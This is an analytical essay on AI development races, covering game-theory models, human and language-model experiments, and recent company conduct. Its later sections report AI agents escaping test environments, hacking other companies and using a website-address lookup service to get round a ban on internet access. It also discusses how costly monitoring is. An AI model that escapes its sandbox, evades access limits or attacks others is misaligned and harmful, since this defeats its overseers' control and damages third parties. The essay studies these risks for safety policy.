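Disagreement about the hazard also undermines pacing. If one firm in the earlier example thinks the hazard is 15% a year and its rival thinks it is 5%, the rival will want to race whatever the first firm does. The worried firm would have to think the hazard was above 20% for slowing down alone to be worthwhile. It would also have to be ahead, because a follower that slows down does nothing to reduce the danger.

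The least worried developer may therefore set the pace for everyone. Rendall and colleagues relate this to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to decide the outcome when any of them can act alone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were probably never close to the frontier, but one careless developer among the leaders would be enough to set the pace.

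Experts are divided on the risk of catastrophe, which leaves racers room to disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, so most put the chance below even. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom, so two people who agree about everything else can still disagree about which game they are playing.

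Developers may also disagree about whose system is safer. In Tan's game with no share for the follower, leading is then better than following by

*π*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × [*π*(own) − *π*(rival)].

*D* no longer cancels, but it pushes a developer towards deploying if that developer trusts itself more than its rival. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With *I* at 1 and *D* at 20, a developer that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 45% will deploy at any positive value. With *D* at 200, the developer will do so even if it puts its rival's chance at 49.5%. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to deploy first, and a warning shot would make them more eager.

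Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier and in Elon Musk's decision to found xAI. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one will be wrong.

The same term restrains a developer that thinks its rival is safer. If it puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 60%, it will wait for a value of 6 instead of 2, or 42 if *D* is 200. OpenAI's old promise to step aside depended on this kind of trust in a rival's safety.

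## Is it safer for rivals to know how close they are?

Many reformers want AI companies to reveal more about their best systems, including those they use only internally. The 2013 model suggests that this could backfire, because fierce rivals usually take less care when they know one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". They also noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

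### Finding out who is ahead

Learning about a rival can make a developer more careful or less careful. Suppose two teams in the 2013 model have capabilities between 0 and 2, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

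| Capabilities of the two teams | Leader's safety if it knows only its own capability | Leader's safety if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Two strong teams become reckless when they learn that they are almost level, but a middling team becomes more careful when it learns that its rival is far behind.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the balance between these effects depends on luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's score, *k*, is still its capability minus its safety level, but the higher score no longer wins automatically. State 1 wins with probability

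e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, a coin toss decides the winner, and as *m* becomes very large, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model. Suppose two evenly matched states are equally careful, and one then lowers its safety by a tenth of the maximum. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6 and to 88% if *m* is 20.

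If both states know they are level, a small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a state's chance of winning by *mε*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut costs *ε*/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. Gain and cost balance at

*s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.9, level states choose full safety when *m* is 2, but safety of only 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when *m* is 20.

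Emery-Xu and colleagues ran simulations with that enmity and capabilities of up to 1.44, comparing states that knew both capabilities with states that knew only their own. Knowing both was more dangerous when *m* was above 6 and safer below 6. At lower *m*, luck plays a larger part, so level states gain less by undercutting each other, and the reassuring effect of discovering a large gap matters more. States that knew neither capability were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

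A near-tie can be even worse if the loser's system is dangerous too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is maximal, states that know nothing about capabilities may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner's system were dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining time fairly accurately. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities will be safest early in the race and most dangerous in the last months of a near-tie, when outsiders would most want to see them.

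Their historical evidence is weaker than their theory. One example is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his arsenal and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles, which fits the prediction that a state will gamble if it thinks it is weak. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to their 40. But they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after they knew they were well ahead.

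### Finding out whether a rival is keeping an agreement

The states in that model choose once and can't make agreements. Firms that have agreed to pace themselves need to know whether a rival has slowed down as promised. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its pacing model in which each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag *L*.

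Suppose both firms have been advancing at the speed of safety research, *g*, a fraction of full speed, and one of them starts racing in secret. If its rival takes time *L* to notice, the cheating firm builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but the lead doesn't shrink, because both firms are now moving at full speed. If the rival takes six months to notice and safety research moves at half speed, the cheating firm keeps a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

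A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, and eventually the threat of a race no longer deters it. The next table uses the invented profits and discount rate from the earlier example of two pacing firms.

| Hazard while racing | Longest lag at which both firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 10% a year or less | None |
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | 3.1 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any lag |

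The limits look generous partly because progress in the example is slow. Full-speed development raises a firm's profit by only 40% a year. If everything happened ten times as fast, including the hazard and the discounting, the limit of 3.1 years would shrink to less than four months.

This version of the model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. In practice, a company could use the system for its own research and build a larger lead, so its rival might need to find out sooner. Both companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them.

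But Fudenberg and Koh show that faster news isn't always better. In their model, firms can stop but never restart, and each suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. In one example, a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, but the danger is high enough for even that chance to matter.

If the model's time units are years, both firms can still decide to stop immediately when news that one has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the other. When the news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both race until disaster. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse.

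### Why both results can be right

In the opening case, each of the two laboratories wrongly believes it is ahead, so it will finish its tests if it trusts its rival to finish too. If someone proved to both that they were level, both would release early. Proof that the other laboratory would finish its tests would instead lead each to finish its own, because its only reason to hurry would be gone.

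Rivals that know they are level need an agreement, and each must be able to check that the other is keeping it. With the payoffs in the two-by-two table, a laboratory that secretly breaks the agreement by releasing early gets 85. If its rival notices in time to release early as well, each gets 40, less than the 50 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is not worthwhile if the rival has more than a 78% chance of noticing in time.

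Close rivals can start racing when they learn who is ahead, but information about who is keeping an agreement can prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may have different effects where agreements are possible. A monitor could in principle report that both companies were within an agreed limit without publishing their scores.

But it is hard to reveal one without the other. If the agreement caps capability, a report that one company has reached the cap shows that it is at least level with its rival. In the pacing strategy, the leader slows down to let the follower catch up, so both have to know the gap. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two sides could hardly settle those terms without agreeing on who was behind.

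### The race against a German bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies didn't know whether they had a serious rival in building an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb prompted the first American and British efforts to build one, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). Émigré scientists, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, raised the alarm. Makhijani points out that Germany had first-rate physicists, who presumably understood what nuclear fission could do.

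*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that the Germans had concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build an atomic bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build a bomb, still feared that Germany would get there first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered an intelligence operation, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got.

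Allied analysts had to work from fragments of information from many sources. The Allies kept racing for more than two years after Germany had dropped out of the race to build a bomb. Preston (2017) explains that the analysts wrongly assumed the German government was still trying to build one, and didn't learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945.

The project continued anyway. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, one of the project's physicists, told Makhijani that the scientists had never expected Japan to be the target and had worried only about a German bomb, never a Japanese one.

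Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed who took part. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. It is less clear that better intelligence would have ended the project. News that Germany had failed arrived before the first test, but by then the United States had a nearly finished weapon and was still at war with Japan.

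Openness in the other direction could have been dangerous for the Allies. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), much of the project's secrecy was meant mainly to stop Germany from learning about it. If the Germans had discovered that their enemies thought a bomb was feasible and were building one, they might have revived their own programme. The Allies would have benefited most if information had flowed only towards them, but a rival is unlikely to agree to such an arrangement.

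### Can talk of a race create one?

In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* takes this account from the New Yorker and adds that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, as a real race could. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, likewise argued that the main danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

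Even a little talk may have this effect. In the opening case, a laboratory should release early if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance (about 14%) that its rival will. A warning that raised its estimate from 10% to 15% would be enough to change its decision. If the rival heard the same warning about the first laboratory, both would release early and the warning would seem correct.

Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

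The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view. It also acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, so those companies could be racing even if their government isn't.

Others think the race is real and that denying it does harm. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, as countries developed algorithms for different military uses. The National Interest's *Explained* reports Graham Allison's concern that there were no controls on AI's effects on strategic stability, or even a dialogue about them. Governments that deny they are competing have little reason to negotiate such controls. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accept that talk of a race reflects real changes, including competition for researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

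The payoffs in the opening case show why developers find warnings of a race so persuasive. A laboratory that releases early when its rival would have waited gets 85 instead of 100, a loss of 15. If it waits when its rival is about to release, it gets −5 instead of 85, a loss of 90. From its own point of view, it is right to worry much more about missing a real race than about releasing early unnecessarily.

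An unnecessary early release also endangers everyone else. A laboratory that waits adds nothing to that danger, even if its rival is about to release an equally untested system. So outsiders have more reason than the laboratories to demand evidence that a rival is really racing, unless they care a great deal about who wins.

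## Do people and AI models cut corners when a rival is close?

The formal models predict what developers would do if they understood their payoffs and acted on them. Experiments can test whether people behave that way. Two recent studies use a race game that Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019).

In each round of the game, every developer chooses to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions. Developers earn a little in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of losing everything to a setback, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that risk. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

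If the finish is near, the prize outweighs the earnings from each round, so speed matters most. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5) and carries a risk *p* of a setback. Two developers would both do better by working safely if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. But unsafe work still spreads if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Adding developers widens the range between these two thresholds, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. If the finish is far off, the earnings from each round matter more, and safe strategies win out unless the risk of a setback is low.

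### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned 0.6 to 2.4 points a round, with more for unsafe choices.

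The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had chosen unsafe work in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced this kind of risk too, but a player that lost the race kept its small earnings no matter how often it had chosen unsafe work.

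The next table gives a player's expected points under some simple strategies. A race lasts nine rounds on average.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do much better if both are always safe, and neither gains by switching to unsafe work in every round. But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, because it puts the player half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries a risk of under 7% and raises the player's expected points from 59 to 103. Tied teams in the 2013 model undercut each other for the same reason.

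Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose safe work more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected choices in the race to reflect people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose unsafe work 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced.

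After seeing the early results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum. Its members chose unsafe work 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But this group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. When a regression controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

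The stakes were also small. Someone who would gamble £2 on a 90% maximum risk might be far more careful with a company or with other people's lives.

### Does being behind make people reckless?

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their main regression covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose unsafe work after their rival had done so.

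The size of the effect depends on which other variables the regression includes. When a player had just chosen safe work and was roughly level with its rival, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 83% and 90% in the two versions with the most variables. If that player would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe work, the chance would rise to about 65%.

Fernández Domingos and Han put falling behind in their title, but their evidence for its effect is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe work, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe work by 34% in one full version of the regression and by 27% in the other. The two versions differ only in whether they include each player's first-round choice. The first result has a p-value of 0.048, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 5% of the time if position had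 no effect. That only just meets the usual standard for significance, and the second result, with a p-value of 0.113, doesn't meet it.

Among players who had just chosen unsafe work, the pattern was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. One likely reason is that unsafe work is faster, so people who keep choosing it tend to end up in front. Winners did choose unsafe work more often than losers. In a simpler regression with a single position effect for all players, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe work, but that result wasn't significant either.

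The data therefore don't support a general claim that falling behind makes people reckless. The evidence that people imitate their rivals is stronger, but it also came from searching the data afterwards. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the p-values were 0.057 for the rival's last move and 0.064 for position, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also acknowledge that these are associations, since nobody assigned the rival's moves at random.

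The players most relevant to a near-tie are those who were level. Fernández Domingos and Han don't report how often level players chose unsafe work across the whole race. But everyone was level in the first round, and many people chose unsafe work then, before anyone had fallen behind or seen a rival choose it. Those who started with unsafe work also tended to be less careful later.

Every race in the experiment began level, so the experiment can't show whether closeness itself made people less careful. A better test would randomly give one player in some pairs a small or large head start. Researchers could then compare how much risk people took at each distance. Having a computer play the rival's moves in a random order would also show whether people really copy an unsafe rival.

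### A setback that hits only the winner

The risk in this experiment also differs from the one people fear from AGI, because a setback never hurts the loser. A player can therefore sometimes score more by losing. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always works unsafely, a player who matches every move will tie and can expect 6.8 points. A player who works safely in the first round and unsafely after that stays half a step behind, faces no risk and keeps about 16.6 points.

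A developer can't avoid an AGI catastrophe by coming second. If the winner's setback in the game wiped out both players, the player half a step behind could expect only 1.7 points.

People who share a risk with a rival might take more care because their own recklessness could hurt somebody else, or less because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway. Han and colleagues found that sharing the risk made no difference in their model when the finish was near, but their simulated developers only copy successful strategies, and the model leaves out guilt about harming a rival.

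### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

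Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models chose unsafe work at each level of risk. The next table compares these rates with the human rates, which exclude the first round. The last row gives the rates predicted by an evolutionary model of the game, in which players reliably copy successful strategies.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
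| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these AI models come close to the predicted collapse in unsafe work at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human data only by assuming that players have a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switch strategy at random. Claude Opus 5 switched more sharply, choosing unsafe work almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

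A model with a human-like average doesn't necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players only 14%. This is another reason to doubt that falling behind was the main cause of human recklessness. For GPT-5-nano, the gap carried 44% and the rival's last move 4%. Claude Sonnet 5 was most like people in this respect, with the rival's last move carrying 51%.

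The instructions given to a model had a much larger effect than most features of the race. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues varied the description of the executive running the model's company from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the first to the second raised the rate of unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, its instructions to them could matter more than how close its rivals were.

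Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model became steadily more reckless with more companies in the race. This is weak evidence against theories that more competitors lead to more recklessness, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

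GPT-5-nano did seem to take more risks when it was behind in these larger races. It chose unsafe work 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. But when its instructions favoured risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe work 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is the same sorting effect as in the human data, where reckless players move to the front.

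It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe work also varied from zero to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game.

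A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study didn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so its rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would play.

### Role-playing a race between companies and states

Players in a role-play exercise can negotiate, spy on one another or propose a treaty, none of which the race game allows. The best-documented exercise about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. It usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies.

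In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI technologies to research. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but whether they would hold was a recurring problem. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

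These conclusions are based on what the game's three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an expert, not on a count of what happened in the 43 games. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped develop the game, which was partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. If races in the game tend to end badly, that may partly reflect what its designers already believed, especially since a facilitator decides what each action leads to.

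RAND, an American think tank, has run crisis exercises in which participants play senior US officials dealing with AGI. These exercises can reveal options that officials hadn't considered, or show that they lack information they would need. But a few groups responding to one invented crisis can't show how often a near-tie would lead real officials to accept more risk. To measure that, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times, randomly vary the size of the lead, and record how much safety work each team cut.

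### A real race to publish first

Only a few companies are racing to build AGI, so there are few real cases to study. But structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have raced each other many times. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and two teams may be working on the same protein without knowing how far along the other is, much like the two laboratories in the opening case.

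Corner-cutting is unusually easy to measure in structural biology because scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to study whether competition makes the work worse.

Hill and Stein couldn't directly observe how much competition a team expected, so they predicted how many citations each structure would attract. Scientists have more reason to compete over a protein that will bring them attention. The predictions used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Hill and Stein mainly compare structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

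Teams working on the more promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race (about 10% were, compared with 6% of other teams). They also finished about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average structure from the promising group would score below about three quarters of those in the other group.

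Hill and Stein checked whether the gap in quality arises because important proteins are harder to study. When they adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects by the same lead scientist, which rules out the possibility that careless scientists choose the most promising proteins. The gap was still about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

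Scientists at structural-genomics centres have less reason to race. The centres receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and only 19% of their structures appear in a published paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. At these centres, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, and scientists seemed to spend slightly longer on the promising proteins. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should have fallen about as steeply in both groups. The comparison isn't perfect, because the centres tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins.

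Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition they were told to expect on a project. Those told to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This tests more directly whether competition causes corner-cutting, though it relies on what people said they would do.

Scientists rushed even though coming second still had considerable value. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that the losers of these races got less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This fits Gan's model, in which even a modest reward for being early can make a race much faster.

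Rushing in structural biology mostly wasted money, because later teams usually repeated the work and recovered most of the lost quality. Repeating a typical protein experiment costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that the first team had rushed. A developer that rushed an AGI might not be able to fix its mistake.

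## What have AI companies done when a rival was close?

Nobody scores AI companies' safety tests the way the Protein Data Bank scores protein structures, so outsiders have to rely on launch dates, company statements and what staff tell reporters. This evidence often shows that a company changed a launch date because of a rival, but it is much less informative about whether the company also cut its safety tests.

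### Launches timed against a rival

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the first well-known rush to release competing chatbots. Google and Microsoft announced theirs a day apart in February 2023. Google's first advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, included a mistake about a space telescope. Microsoft let people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and ten days later limited them to five questions per conversation, after the chatbot had produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations. Bloomberg later reported that a senior manager at Google had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. If so, Google assessed the risks but launched Bard despite the warning.

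OpenAI took longer over GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. But five weeks before that release, Microsoft had already launched a Bing chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

The evidence of reduced testing at OpenAI is better for the next two years. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

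In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, which could explain some of the change. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A tester with a few days would need much better tools to find such abilities.

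In some cases, the only known change was an earlier release date. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said his company would bring some releases forward. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" after Google launched Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. An OpenAI executive said the code red had helped but the model had been in development for months. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company dropped tests in either case.

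### Models running without their safeguards

A company can also take risks with a model long before launching it. In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies often hadn't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have acknowledged that their models attacked other companies while being tested without their normal safeguards. In July, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and that hundreds of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses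 on its public versions.

Haste isn't the only possible reason for switching off the filters that make a model refuse. A company has to switch them off to measure how well the model can hack, or it will be testing the filters instead. That doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a company can watch a test without changing the result.

Yang's article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reports a different explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but didn't use them in the test because it had underestimated this system. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its largest training runs, which it had considered most dangerous. This sounds more like misjudgement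 than a reaction to a rival.

Competition could still make a company slow to extend its monitoring, because monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, if the same overhead applied to all of a laboratory's research computing, the laboratory would work about 9% more slowly and lose about a month each year. The actual loss would be smaller, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been less than two months apart on public tests.

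Chan also suspected that the safety results companies publish don't always reflect how they use their models. A company could run every test on the version it plans to sell while its researchers work with a less restricted one. Even a full set of published tests would then reveal little about the risk inside the company.

### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at least four times in 2026.

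| Company and period | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from spring | General release of Mythos | More than four months | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, July to August | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Another escape from a test environment |
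| Anthropic, November to January | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos and let only a limited group of organisations use it, to find and fix flaws in their software. This gave defenders some time, but OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so Anthropic couldn't decide by itself when the public would get a model that capable.

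In its first pause, in late July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

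OpenAI's own rules caused part of the slowdown. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

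By 11 September, five weeks after that announcement, OpenAI had launched Astra. Altman was by then discussing a joint pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Five weeks may have been enough to put the safeguards in place, so the quick launch doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any. But Altman had said in August that new models would arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), so OpenAI expected the pause to have little effect on its next launch.

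The pause did come at an awkward time for OpenAI. Liu reported that investors were disappointed with its growth. It had taken in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. A company that cared only about catching up would have been reluctant to stop any training, but OpenAI also had to consider how another attack by its agents would damage its reputation.

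On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access used a service that looks up website addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time it also stopped running them. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further tests in which people tried to break the system, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

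This is the only one of the four cases in which a company is known to have stopped using its best models internally. Such a pause removes the research advantage of a private model and reduces the danger from a system that already exists. OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, gives two reasons for caution about how much those 11 days achieved. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, and the day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had fixed the gap it knew about and added other protections, including a ban on internet access during training of its most advanced models, but it restarted before other weaknesses had been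 found.

### How much is six weeks worth?

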